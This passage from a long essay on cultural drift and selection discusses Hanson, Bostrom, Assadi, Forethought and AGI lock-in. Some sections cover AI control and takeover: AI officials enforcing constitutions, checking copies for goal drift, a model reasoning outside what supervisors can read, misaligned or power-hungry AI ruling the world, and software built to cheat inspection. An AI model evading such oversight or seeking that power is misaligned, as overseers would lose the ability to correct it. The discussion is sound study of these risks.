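If the trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with large families would then take over. He says there are about 400,000 Amish and their numbers double every 20 years. At that rate they would match today's world population in a little under 300 years. He thinks Christians took over the Roman Empire by growing this fast for three centuries. The Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, don't share his love of open inquiry, and he expects it to disappear along with much else, including democracy and equality between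 the sexes. The new civilisation would eventually grow rich and start to drift too.

Critics find this naive, and Hanson partly agrees. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, he said he had called it a straightforward projection to admit that it was naive. He thinks it is more likely than any other specific scenario, but not very likely.

In Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the interviewer calls the forecast about innovation the weakest part of the argument. The forecast relies on economic models in which fewer people have fewer new ideas, and Charles Jones, the economist behind one of them, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and other research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. AI could also do the work of the missing researchers. Hanson doubted that cheap enough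 human-level AI would arrive in time, which the interviewer thought quite pessimistic given recent progress. But norms could still drift even if innovation continued, so this objection doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

### By whose standard is drift bad?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the problem that if the Amish replace a liberal society, selection has worked as it should. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from the outside, but the losses he warns about, such as liberty and technology, matter only to people who already value them. The essay suggests that he could simply say that liberal societies have too few children and that losing those societies would be bad.

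Hanson agreed that this is why the loss matters, and said he takes an outside view so that people will notice the threat. Elsewhere he says that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs to have descendants. So in this argument, "maladaptive" only means that something is predicted not to last, and a person who doesn't care about the distant future has no reason to be alarmed.

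A culture can spread by recruiting people as well as by raising them. One commenter pointed out that slavery lost support without most of its supporters dying. Values can survive after the families that first held them die out, as long as other people keep adopting them. So Hanson's reply about descendants is strongest for norms that only parents can pass on, and weaker for a taste in music or a belief in free speech.

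The interviewer also suspected that Hanson's reasoning was circular. Hanson says our culture is failing because we resist natural selection, yet he wants to save parts of it from natural selection. But he doesn't want to save everything. A culture could give up some of the norms that hurt its chances of survival in order to keep others.

### Could the changes be improvements?

One commenter pointed out that someone in 1500 would have been horrified by women voting, and asked whether drift in values might be good. Another argued on Overcoming Bias that most of what Hanson calls drift is a move from irrational to rational norms, which education and prosperity have made possible. The campaign for women's votes in New Zealand supports both commenters, since it succeeded by changing minds.

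This is a good reason to reject the idea that norms have been moving at random. In the model, people who think about their norms can push them towards what they would endorse on reflection. Hanson's main worry remains, though, because a better norm can still fail to last. If the most just society in the world has one child per couple, its norms will last only if people from outside adopt them.

### Does selection among cultures matter that much?

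If selection among whole cultures was never very strong, its decline can't have done much damage. The interviewer noted that ideas move easily between groups, and that two companies' finance departments may have more in common with each other than with their own engineering departments. A commenter on Overcoming Bias read the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work as showing that change within human cultures matters more than competition between them.

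Hanson limits his argument to norms that everyone in a large group has to share. Where people can experiment on their own, as they do with technology and business methods, he thinks evolution is working better than ever. His argument has some historical support, since farming spread through Europe mainly because farming families grew and displaced foragers. But farming is a way of getting food, so it is poor evidence about how norms of marriage or government spread.

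Other critics think variety is growing again, as American influence declines and the internet divides into separate communities. One reply was that people in different online communities still live under the same laws. Hanson grants that the trend fluctuates but thinks the world has clearly become more uniform over centuries. People also correct some mistakes quickly, without any culture dying. Investors who believe in conspiracy theories tend to lose money, and measles returns when people stop vaccinating. A norm that lowers the birth rate gives no such early warning, because having no children is often pleasant for the people who choose it.

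### Will low fertility correct itself?

Birth rates may recover once societies have adjusted to modern life, since people generally like having children, but the evidence for this has weakened. Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari, using data from 2005, reported that fertility rises again in the most developed countries. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* confirms that fertility rose in the countries they identified, but it peaked in about 2009. Weil finds no rebound in the 2019 data.

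Weil also explains why we shouldn't expect one. For most of history, larger populations made people poorer, and poverty led to fewer births and more deaths. This held population growth to an average of about 0.04 per cent a year between the birth of Christ and 1500. In rich countries, more people no longer means less food, and higher incomes no longer lead to more children. So nothing draws fertility towards 2.1, and governments have had little success in moving it there. Japan has been trying to raise its rate since it fell to 1.57 in 1989, but Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025* gives the latest figure as 1.14.

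Selection might eventually raise fertility even if governments can't. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes models by Kolk and colleagues in which 80 per cent of people start with a preference for small families. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, the descendants of those who want large families come to dominate. Low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing at a high rate, much like the constant cultural change that Hanson describes.

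Fertility may therefore correct itself, but the birth rate would recover because people with different values had replaced those who had few children. This wouldn't reassure Hanson, who expects the Amish to win in the same way. A commenter replied that the Amish may become more liberal as their numbers grow, and the interviewer noted that many of his open-minded friends come from large, conservative families. Hanson thinks such converts sustain a liberal society only while it is still big and attractive enough to draw them in.

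### Making what we value part of a package

By 2026 Hanson was arguing on Overcoming Bias that anything unusual about our civilisation, such as open inquiry, will last only as part of a package of norms and practices that competes well.

In the interview, he illustrates this with a foundation that leaves small computer drives around the world, full of music and books, for people to find after a collapse. Someone who only listens to the music will be no better at surviving than the neighbours, who may regard the drives as satanic and destroy them. Hanson would add software that helps the finder do something useful. People would then have a reason to protect the drives, and the music would survive with the software.

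He thinks capitalism is the most powerful way to build such packages, because firms try many different things and the bad ones fail quickly. In his account, the harshest forms of competition have always driven the most cultural change. Among farmers this was war, which religions came to support, and in the industrial era it has been business. He would let businesses run more of the things that culture now keeps from them, including governments and the raising of children. His list of options includes for-profit orphanages that sell their children at 18. This would revive a form of slavery and so destroy a freedom that most people want any package to protect.

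One of his milder proposals is to allow foundations that reinvest all their returns. He says a late nineteenth-century British court ruling prevented this. Such foundations would grow until they had pushed interest rates down to the growth rate of the economy, and investors would then care more about the distant future. A promise of £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £7,600 today at 5 per cent interest, and about £138,000 at 2 per cent.

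The alternatives are hardly more attractive. Dividing the world into many isolated groups would restore variety but slow innovation, and someone would have to keep the groups apart. More war and disease would restore selection but would kill many people. Hanson is more hopeful about AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that people who don't want markets to run human life may still let them shape AI systems, whose cultures could then evolve. He thinks people might block this by loving AIs enough to protect them from markets, or by fearing them enough to require that they keep to human values. Many people would see that requirement as the whole point of AI safety. A commenter asked why we should want AI cultures to adapt better when the obvious adaptation would be to do without us.

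Hanson's faith in capitalism has two other problems. The first is that richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, though commenters on Overcoming Bias disagreed about whether to blame capitalism or prosperity. Hanson can reply that firms have no stake in how many children people have, which is why he wants to give firms one. The second is that he is unsure markets would support abstract inquiry, the thing he most wants to save. Markets would make a culture competitive, but other people would have to make open inquiry part of it.

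A culture can also copy part of a package and leave out the rest. Suppose a culture's business methods add 2 percentage points to its growth rate, and its support for open inquiry subtracts 1 point. It will outgrow a culture that has neither. But a third culture that copies the methods without the inquiry will grow faster still and eventually outnumber both, as the hard workers outnumbered the people who kept their leisure. A package therefore protects a value only if the value slows growth little or not at all, or is hard to separate from the rest. The music on Hanson's drives is safe from this kind of competition because deleting it would gain the owner so little.

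### Keeping values without selection

Ending competition would remove one threat to what people value, but it wouldn't keep their values from changing. In the model, a norm drifts without limit if nothing corrects it, while selection keeps it near whatever spreads. To keep it anywhere else, people have to correct it themselves. If teachers, courts and archives remove a tenth of the deviation each generation, the norm's typical distance from the point people have chosen settles at 2.3, the same as under selection.

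Such maintenance needs a fixed reference. A generation that only tries to agree with its parents will pass on whatever errors its parents made, just as an unaccompanied choir can slide gradually out of tune even if every singer matches the others. A written constitution is closer to a fixed reference, though judges can reinterpret it. Machines that preserve values without error could make the random steps much smaller, but people would still have to choose which values to give them.

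## What would it take to steer or stop selection?

A society that corrects its own values can still be outcompeted by one that doesn't. Bostrom therefore treats the control of evolution as a coordination problem. If eudaemonic agents, who are conscious and do more than compete, are less fit than agents who do whatever spreads fastest, and only some people choose the eudaemonic life, the others will eventually take over. He thinks people could prevent this either by stopping non-eudaemonic agents from appearing or by changing the conditions so that eudaemonic agents spread at least as well.

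### Preventing unwanted variants

Preventing accidental mutations is the easy part. Uploads could compare each copy with the original several times before running it. Engineers could encrypt the instructions of a self-replicating machine so that almost any random change would destroy it. Doctors could scan embryos for unwanted mutations.

But new kinds of agent can arise in ways that no check on copying would catch. A mind that combines modules from several other minds may behave unlike any of them, and an enhancement may have side effects. A child may grow up to care only about winning, or learn to from a book. Bostrom thinks preventing all this might require a completely static society, with no experiments on oneself and no social reorganisation, and he considers such a society undesirable in itself.

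Prevention is also too late, since he assumes that some people alive today would become non-eudaemonic agents if they could. They would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen. He supports prevention only as a supplement, for cases where the harm is clear and little would be lost by preventing it. One example is a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

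He also suggests "safety pacts" for people who want to enhance themselves without losing their values. Before the change, you give someone you trust, perhaps a copy of yourself, the power to reverse it if you become someone you would not have approved of. This could help people who are afraid of changing, but it would not restrain someone who wants to become a better competitor.

### Changing what succeeds

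Laws and customs already affect which ways of life spread, and Bostrom proposes adjusting them on purpose. He aims to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep those resources from falling to zero. He does not want to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent, since many would be harmless and some would be as useful to us as other species are now.

In Bostrom's first scenario, minds give up their own abilities and rent specialised modules instead. A government could ban this outsourcing, but the ban would be expensive because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep their own abilities.

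An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose outsourcers' wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and whole minds' wealth by 2 per cent, and each group owns half of the total. An annual tax of 0.5 per cent of the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the whole minds, makes both groups grow at 2.5 per cent. A ban would have reduced growth to 2 per cent for everyone. If outsourcers own a share x of all wealth, the tax rate that keeps the shares steady is

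(3% − 2%) × (1 − x)

When outsourcers own 90 per cent, a tax of only 0.1 per cent is enough to protect the eudaemonic minority. Protecting a small minority is therefore much cheaper than protecting a large one.

Taxes alone might not be enough for uploads, which could copy themselves faster than any economy could grow. A law could limit each upload to one copy every 25 years. If none died, their numbers would grow by about 2.8 per cent a year, and average income could hold steady or rise as long as the economy grew by 3 per cent.

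### Why not leave it to the market?

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that markets would protect eudaemonic agents. The argument for relying on markets is that people who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them, much as people now pay for holidays without governments seeing a need to tax investment to encourage them.

One danger is theft by powerful non-eudaemonic agents, who might seize property in a coup, take it through many small attacks, or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Agents with enough influence to get unfair laws passed could also have the tax he proposes repealed.

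Another reason is that the owners' values may change. Suppose both groups grow equally fast and neither takes the other's resources, but in each generation 1 per cent of eudaemonic agents become non-eudaemonic and 0.1 per cent of the others become eudaemonic. The eudaemonic share eventually settles at one in eleven, where the two flows are equal.

Bostrom's remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, which people can enjoy without paying for it. Suppose a million people would each pay £100 to ensure it, and a fund of £10 million would be enough. If everyone gave £10, each would be £90 better off. But one person's £10 covers only a millionth of the cost, so on average it brings that person a benefit of about a hundredth of a penny. Because that is far less than £10, everyone keeps the money and the fund fails.

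### Why local control is not enough

Suppose one country adopts the tax and grows at 2.5 per cent a year, while an equally rich neighbour has only outsourcers and grows at 3 per cent. After 1,000 years the neighbour is about 148 times as rich. If these are daily growth rates, as they might be for uploads, the same gap develops in less than three years. Bostrom concludes that a local power can't end selection, because selection reappears at a higher level, among the powers themselves. A government that expected this might also abandon the tax long before its rivals forced it to.

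He argues that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no competitors to overtake it if it grew more slowly. It would also have to prevent challenges from within. A war between shifting alliances might eventually produce a singleton, if the winners could bind themselves permanently to their coalition, but he would rather people created one without a war.

He allows a singleton to take many forms:

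- a democratic world government
- a world dictatorship
- a benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful machine
- a stable alliance of leading powers
- a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement

The moral code is the hardest to imagine, but it fits the definition on the EA Forum, which requires only that humanity behave roughly like one coherent agent. A singleton could leave most people's lives alone. Bostrom thinks it could permit experiments, as long as it kept the power to step in if one turned out badly.

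His argument shows that a country which taxes growth will fall behind, but not that it will disappear. Whether it survives depends on how well small powers can defend themselves.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks people might avoid an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen, if there were a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

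A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. It might grow out of existing institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be building weapons illegally. The agency cannot use force, but if bodies like it could enforce their decisions, they would amount to a world government.

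It might also come through conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration raising some country from 15 per cent to 95. If that country grew by the same factor as Britain relative to the rest of the world, it would reach only about 76 per cent. Even a country with 95 per cent of world output might not be able to conquer states with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

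Bostrom thinks political units have tended to grow larger over history and that this trend would end in a singleton. Assadi answers that no state has ever ruled the world, and that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Strong coordination would do the same job without a single government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for their starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the system themselves. But they worked close together, whereas governments can hide much of what they do.

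Secrecy is one of the main obstacles Assadi describes. The United States would find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that might help an enemy prevent the retaliation. Another obstacle is that governments can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of the disputed land without fighting. That land makes it stronger, and it may then demand the rest.

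Countries might deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or build machines together to enforce it, but one side could secretly rig a joint machine. A 2015 programming contest asked for software that would appear to inspect nuclear weapons honestly but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Even perfect verification would not persuade a rival that valued only growth to sign a treaty that gave it nothing it wanted.

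Only one of Assadi's conditions, a strong defensive advantage, goes beyond Bostrom's argument, since Bostrom already counts a stable alliance as a singleton. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships to reach them. A future community might compete hard until it was safe, and then live as it pleased. Its members would have to give up present consumption for a benefit in the distant future, and Assadi is unsure that people would do this. Strong borders would not stop selection inside them, so the community would still need rules like Bostrom's taxes.

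### A lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future

Assadi assumes, for the sake of calculation, that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. Its probability must then be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of those)

He does not argue for particular numbers. With invented inputs, the bound might be

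0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist but fail to restrain competition. If that happened in half of the 30 per cent of cases with a world government, the probability would be at least 0.36.

If Assadi's assumption is false, 0.21 is no longer a lower bound. Competition might happen to favour a future that people would have chosen, or people with good values might keep up by copying their rivals' methods. If the chance of either were one in four when all three conditions were absent, the 0.21 would fall to about 0.16.

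The inputs are also easy to get wrong because each depends on the ones before it. The mistrust that prevents a world government may prevent treaties too, and raising 0.6 to 0.8 to account for this gives 0.28. But a world without a world government may be one where defence is strong, since strong defence makes conquest difficult. Lowering 0.5 to 0.3 for that reason gives about 0.13. Assadi also reduces the result to allow for the chance that people go extinct or lose control to AI first. If that chance is 10 per cent, 0.21 becomes 0.19.

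The calculation does show how much confidence it would take to dismiss the problem. To get the bound below 1 per cent with three equal inputs, each would have to be less than about 0.215, which means thinking each condition nearly 80 per cent likely even after the earlier ones had failed. The history of world government and treaties hardly justifies that much confidence. However, the bound is on the probability that competition decides the future, not the probability that the result is bad.

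### Could AI keep values the same?

Any of these arrangements would need officials who still wanted to enforce it thousands of years later. Human officials die, and their successors often disagree with them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the first full account of how AI officials might do better. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

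Writing preserves only part of what people think. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that new technology has created. But an institution could store a whole mind that understood its founders' values and run it whenever a difficult question arose.

Copies need not deteriorate either. Suppose each digit in a copy has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of the wrong digit winning is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies too far apart for a single fire or earthquake to reach them all.

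Ending ageing might not keep human rulers in power much longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which dictators who did not age would stay in power only four years longer on average. Rivals and rebels remove many of them before they die of old age. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI officials with backups would be safe from both old age and assassination, and they would not necessarily join a coup.

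Exact copying does not prevent every kind of value drift. An AI has to learn about a changing world, and if its goals are spread through many habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning may change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- An institution could restart an AI from its original state and tell it only what it needs to know to judge a case.
- It could give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their answers.
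- It could have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more.

If 101 copies of an AI vote, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, a majority will almost never drift together. But if the same new argument misleads all of them, they will all vote the wrong way. An institution that feared this could refuse to consider such arguments, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues hope few would go that far. They also warn that resetting and testing AIs could wrong them if their welfare matters morally.

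The institution might be stable against everything except voting or moral reflection, so it wouldn't have to preserve particular opinions. Later generations could still change their minds, which would answer some of the worry about earlier generations locking in their mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aliens aside. They are more confident about preserving information than about keeping an AI's goals the same.

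### From possible to likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about whether such stability is feasible. The research organisation Forethought also argues that people will probably try to achieve it, perhaps this century. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could give an AGI a constitution to enforce and control of the army and police. It would store copies of the AGI in many places and reload the original to check that later versions had kept to their goals, as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military AIs were loyal to the treaty.

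Forethought also expects people to design most new minds. A dictator could design citizens who sincerely agreed with the regime, and would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents who chose their children's values might end the disagreement between generations that has helped change moral views.

A government that can secure its power for 10 years may use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, so its system need not be permanent from the start. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The argument works only if the risk of failure falls as the periods get longer. With a constant 10 per cent risk per period, a government has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent. Past governments have not managed this,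 but they had to rely on human officials.

### Evidence from AI training

An AI can preserve values only if someone first manages to give it the right ones. Anthropic trains its Claude models to have a particular character, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

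This is a serious problem for an AI that has to enforce a constitution for millions of years, because it will meet many situations its designers never imagined. Suppose training makes an AI honest with customers but not with other AIs. Exact copying will preserve this flaw, and resetting the AI will restore it. The vote among 101 copies won't help either, because they all have the same flaw.

Some training does carry over to situations unlike it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas that was very different from the training. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved test scores, but not the results of separate audits. Good behaviour on a test is therefore weak evidence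 of good values if the training resembled the test.

Checking an AI's goals may also be getting harder. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Supervisors who read the written reasoning would therefore miss more of how the model reached its answers. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Both the supervision that Finnveden and colleagues describe and Forethought's treaties would probably depend on such tools.

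These results are about today's methods and don't show that stable values are impossible. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could take as long as it liked, use expensive methods, and settle for AIs no more capable than people. But companies are training far more capable models while racing each other, and the institution would have to become dominant before it could take its time. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI may end up ruling the world.

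### Slowing, steering and stopping compared

Besides steering or stopping selection, people could slow it, which would give them more time without changing its direction. The three policies differ in what officials would have to detect and whose behavior they would have to restrict.

| | Slowing | Steering | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A limit on how often uploads may copy themselves | A tax on outsourcing that pays for whole minds | A ban on all new kinds of mind |
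| What officials must detect | Copies, computing power and launches | Which agents are eudaemonic, or which practices harm them | Every new variant, including new ideas and motives |
| Whom the rule must bind | Anyone who could overtake those who slow down | Every power that could outgrow the rest | Everyone |
| Distant settlements | Delay launches | Send the rules and their enforcers with the settlers | Forbid settlement, or send only settlers who cannot change |

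Slowing selection is the easiest option to check, because officials can count copies without judging anyone's motives. If a limit halves the gap between two growth rates, the change takes twice as long. This delay helps only if people use it to find a better solution. Slowing technology is a different policy and could backfire. Assadi warns that it would give selection more time to work.

A competitor can sometimes slow down alone, but only within limits. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 to improve safety and security. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. A company can survive one six-week delay, but if it delayed every model by six weeks and its rivals did not, it would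 keep falling further behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws that would apply to other developers too, including measures to control the pace of AI development.

Steering selection needs better information. A government that subsidises conscious minds must be able to recognise them, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Whatever test it uses will also affect which minds succeed. If a simple unconscious program can pass the test at a tenth of the cost of a conscious mind, the subsidy will help that program spread. Taxing something visible, such as outsourcing, avoids this problem, but competitors will look for substitutes that the law does not cover.

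Stopping requires the most information and the most control, since a new motive can arise in a single mind that looks the same as before. Missing one such mind need not be a disaster if officials keep looking. Suppose they miss one agent among ten billion, and its descendants multiply 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else. Those descendants would take about 2,300 years to become half the population, which leaves plenty of time to notice them. If they multiplied 1 per cent a day faster, it would take a little over six years.

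The policies can also work together. Bostrom's singleton would steer most agents with taxes, ban a few of the most dangerous types, and delay space settlement until it could control the process.

### Enforcing rules across space

Distance makes ordinary law enforcement useless. If settlers 1,000 light years away break a rule, the news takes 1,000 years to arrive and any response takes at least another 1,000. Over those 2,000 years, if a group grew 1 per cent a year faster than its neighbours, the ratio of its population to theirs would increase about 485 million times.

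Bostrom thinks this is fundamentally a technical problem. A singleton could build a desire to obey its basic laws into every settler it sent out, and require settlers to do the same for their descendants. As technology improved, it would require stricter checks, so the chance of a colony breaking away would approach zero.

That chance would have to fall quickly, because the number of colonies would be growing. Suppose each colony founds two more, and the risk that a new colony breaks away starts at one in a million. If the risk halves each generation while the number of new colonies doubles, the expected number of breakaways in each generation stays the same, so a colony will eventually break away. If the risk falls by two-thirds each generation, the expected number of breakaways over all time is only about three in a million.

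One breakaway colony would do limited damage if defence were easy, because it could not take its neighbours' territory. It could still race them to unsettled stars.

Postponing settlement would avoid much of this until the technology was ready, but one early launch could undo the delay. If a ship left at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a radio message sent a year later would take 99 years to catch up with it. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A civilisation that used even a small part of the Sun's energy would therefore have to watch everyone who could build a launcher.

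Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious civilisation could instead settle only a few nearby star systems, so that messages between them would take just a few years. If it spread further, its colonies could carry identical rules for resolving differences when they met.

If defence is strong, much will depend on who gets which stars at the start. Forethought points out that a rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. Either could give growth-only agents a permanent share, and later taxes might never reach them. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists space governance and explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. For example, countries might agree to launch nothing for 20 years while they negotiate over the stars.

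Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that even a civilisation that kept control of all its colonies would face the same problem again whenever it met a civilisation from another planet, since that civilisation might have let competition run.

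## When would control be worth its risks?

A civilisation that had restrained its own competitors might fare badly if it met one that had not. An audience member raised this with Carlsmith, who agreed that the restrained civilisation would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race. He doubts that such a meeting will happen, because the simplest explanation for our never having seen aliens is that life is extremely rare. Hanson expects our descendants to meet others in about a billion years if they spread through space. Forethought guesses that if all life on Earth died out, aliens would have about an even chance of eventually settling our part of the universe.

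The argument against control based on this danger has two weaknesses. Letting growth-only agents take over at home to hold off alien ones would protect nothing we care about. A united civilisation with a billion years to prepare could also put part of its resources into defence, which may be enough if defence is easier than attack.

### What control could cost

Hanson expects central rulers to resist expansion into space, because they would find distant settlements hard to control. Bostrom would postpone settlement only until the technology for controlling it was ready. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies beyond our reach each year, so waiting 10,000 years would lose only about two millionths of them. But rulers afraid of losing control might never admit that the technology was ready, and a permanent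 ban would lose nearly all of the galaxies.

Hanson also worries about decay. He thinks competition at the largest scale has so far been the only reliable remedy for systems that rot or destroy themselves. Assadi notes that legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot, much as organisms age. When a firm gets hopelessly tangled in its own procedures, a rival replaces it, but nobody could replace a world government.

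Suppose any government has a 1 per cent chance per century of collapsing beyond repair. A single world government would then have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If there were ten independent governments instead, neighbours could resettle the territory of any that fell, and the chance of all ten falling in any given century would be one in a hundred billion billion. A world government could divide itself into ten provinces, but a flaw in their shared constitution might bring them all down together. The exact copying described in *AGI and Lock-in* would prevent officials from changing, but it wouldn't ensure that their rules stayed suitable.

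A world government might also stagnate, and Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that it could do so without falling behind any rival. He argues that stagnation might even make it more secure, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against changes that threaten the regime. Carlsmith compares such rulers to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Bostrom's singleton could permit experiments, but if Caplan is right, its rulers would have a reason to forbid them.

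Control might also make our moral mistakes permanent, unless it set only how people make decisions. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares that approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which settled on a process that allowed experimentation. But the Convention also protected the slave trade and barred amendments on it before 1808. Americans abolished slavery only after a civil war, which slaveholders might have won if they had had an army of loyal machines.

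The worst possibility is permanent tyranny. Bostrom himself warns that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime more likely to become global and permanent. Forethought adds that people who seize supreme power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to opposing views. Assadi therefore suggests that agreements among many powers may be more promising than a world government.

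He also accepts that a world government could reduce other dangers. If a small group could one day build a weapon capable of destroying civilisation, people might need strict global controls whatever they thought about evolution. Using the same controls to restrain competition would then add less risk.

### A simple test

Let G be the value of the future under good control, B its value under bad control, and C its value if competition continues. If control has a probability p of going well, attempting it has an expected value of pG + (1 − p)B. This is better than C when

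p > (C − B) / (G − B)

The table sets G at 1 and gives the chance of success that control would need.

| If competition continues | Bad control is worth nothing (B = 0) | Bad control is worse than nothing (B = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps most of the value (C = 0.8) | 80% | 87% |
| It keeps half (C = 0.5) | 50% | 67% |
| It keeps very little (C = 0.05) | 5% | 37% |

If competition would keep most of what matters, control is worth trying only if it is fairly likely to succeed. Even a small chance of success is enough when competition would destroy nearly everything, unless failure could produce a world full of suffering. That possibility raises the minimum chance of success in the bottom row from 5 to 37 per cent.

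Hanson accepts this kind of reasoning. He says we might take a chance on an all-powerful AI if we were quite sure that every alternative would lead to almost no value, but he thinks our situation is nothing like that, whereas Alexander thinks it is. Suppose both men gave control a 30 per cent chance of going well and thought bad control would be worth nothing. Alexander, with C at 0.05, would choose control, while Hanson, with C at 0.8, would reject it.

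Hanson and Alexander also disagree about the chance of success. Hanson sees enormous risks in trying to make one AI grow fast enough to conquer everything and in trying to control it afterwards. If he put the chance of success at 3 per cent, he would refuse to try even if he accepted all of Alexander's forecast of what competition will do.

Better forecasts would settle only part of the dispute about C, because people can agree about what will happen but disagree about how good it is. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an intensely competitive economy of uploads ("ems"). In the discussion under *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a commenter said this world would contain very little of what we value. Hanson replied that it would contain a great deal that he values, probably more than the world does today.

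An attempt might also fail to establish any control. Suppose it has an 8 per cent chance of producing good control, 2 per cent of producing bad control and 90 per cent of changing nothing. If nothing changes, the value stays at C, so p should be the chance that control goes well if it takes hold, which here is 80 per cent. If Assadi is right that value erosion may be very hard to prevent, we should expect less benefit from trying, but the threshold stays the same. This assumes that failure does no harm, but a failed bid for world government could start a nuclear war.

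### Whose test is it?

The calculation leaves open whose values should determine G. Forethought notes that it might seem reckless to leave society open to a future fascist takeover, but a fascist could feel the same about leaving it open to liberal democracy. Suppose four factions each value their own rule at 1, anyone else's at 0 and continued competition at 0.2. If each has a 25 per cent chance of winning, fighting for control is worth 0.25 to each, which is more than continued competition, so all four fight. A compromise worth 0.6 to each faction would be much better for them all.

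Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. If AI makes the world enormously rich, a guaranteed 80 per cent of the gains is far better than an 80 per cent chance of all of them and a 20 per cent chance of none.

The test also leaves out rights and legitimacy. A company that was 90 per cent sure it would govern well could pass without asking any of the eight billion people it meant to govern. Carlsmith says that people have learned from dictatorships such as Stalin's to value pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances. These lessons are easy to forget if we picture the future as a contest between agents with different goals. We would then object to a power-hungry AI only because it has the wrong goals, and we might not worry about seeking the same power ourselves.

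Someone who wants to keep the test could subtract the harm of violating rights from G. But a large enough benefit would still justify any violation, which many people would reject. Ignoring checks and balances could also make the test misleading by its own standard, because a ruler whom others can correct is more likely to rule well.

Perhaps nobody will deliberately decide who should be in control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first company or country to build superintelligent AI could gradually become something like a world government, since its board would decide whom the AI obeyed. The paper also considers an outcome in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. If the first outcome is likely, rules about who sits on the board of an AI project matter far more than they seem to.

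### Partial controls

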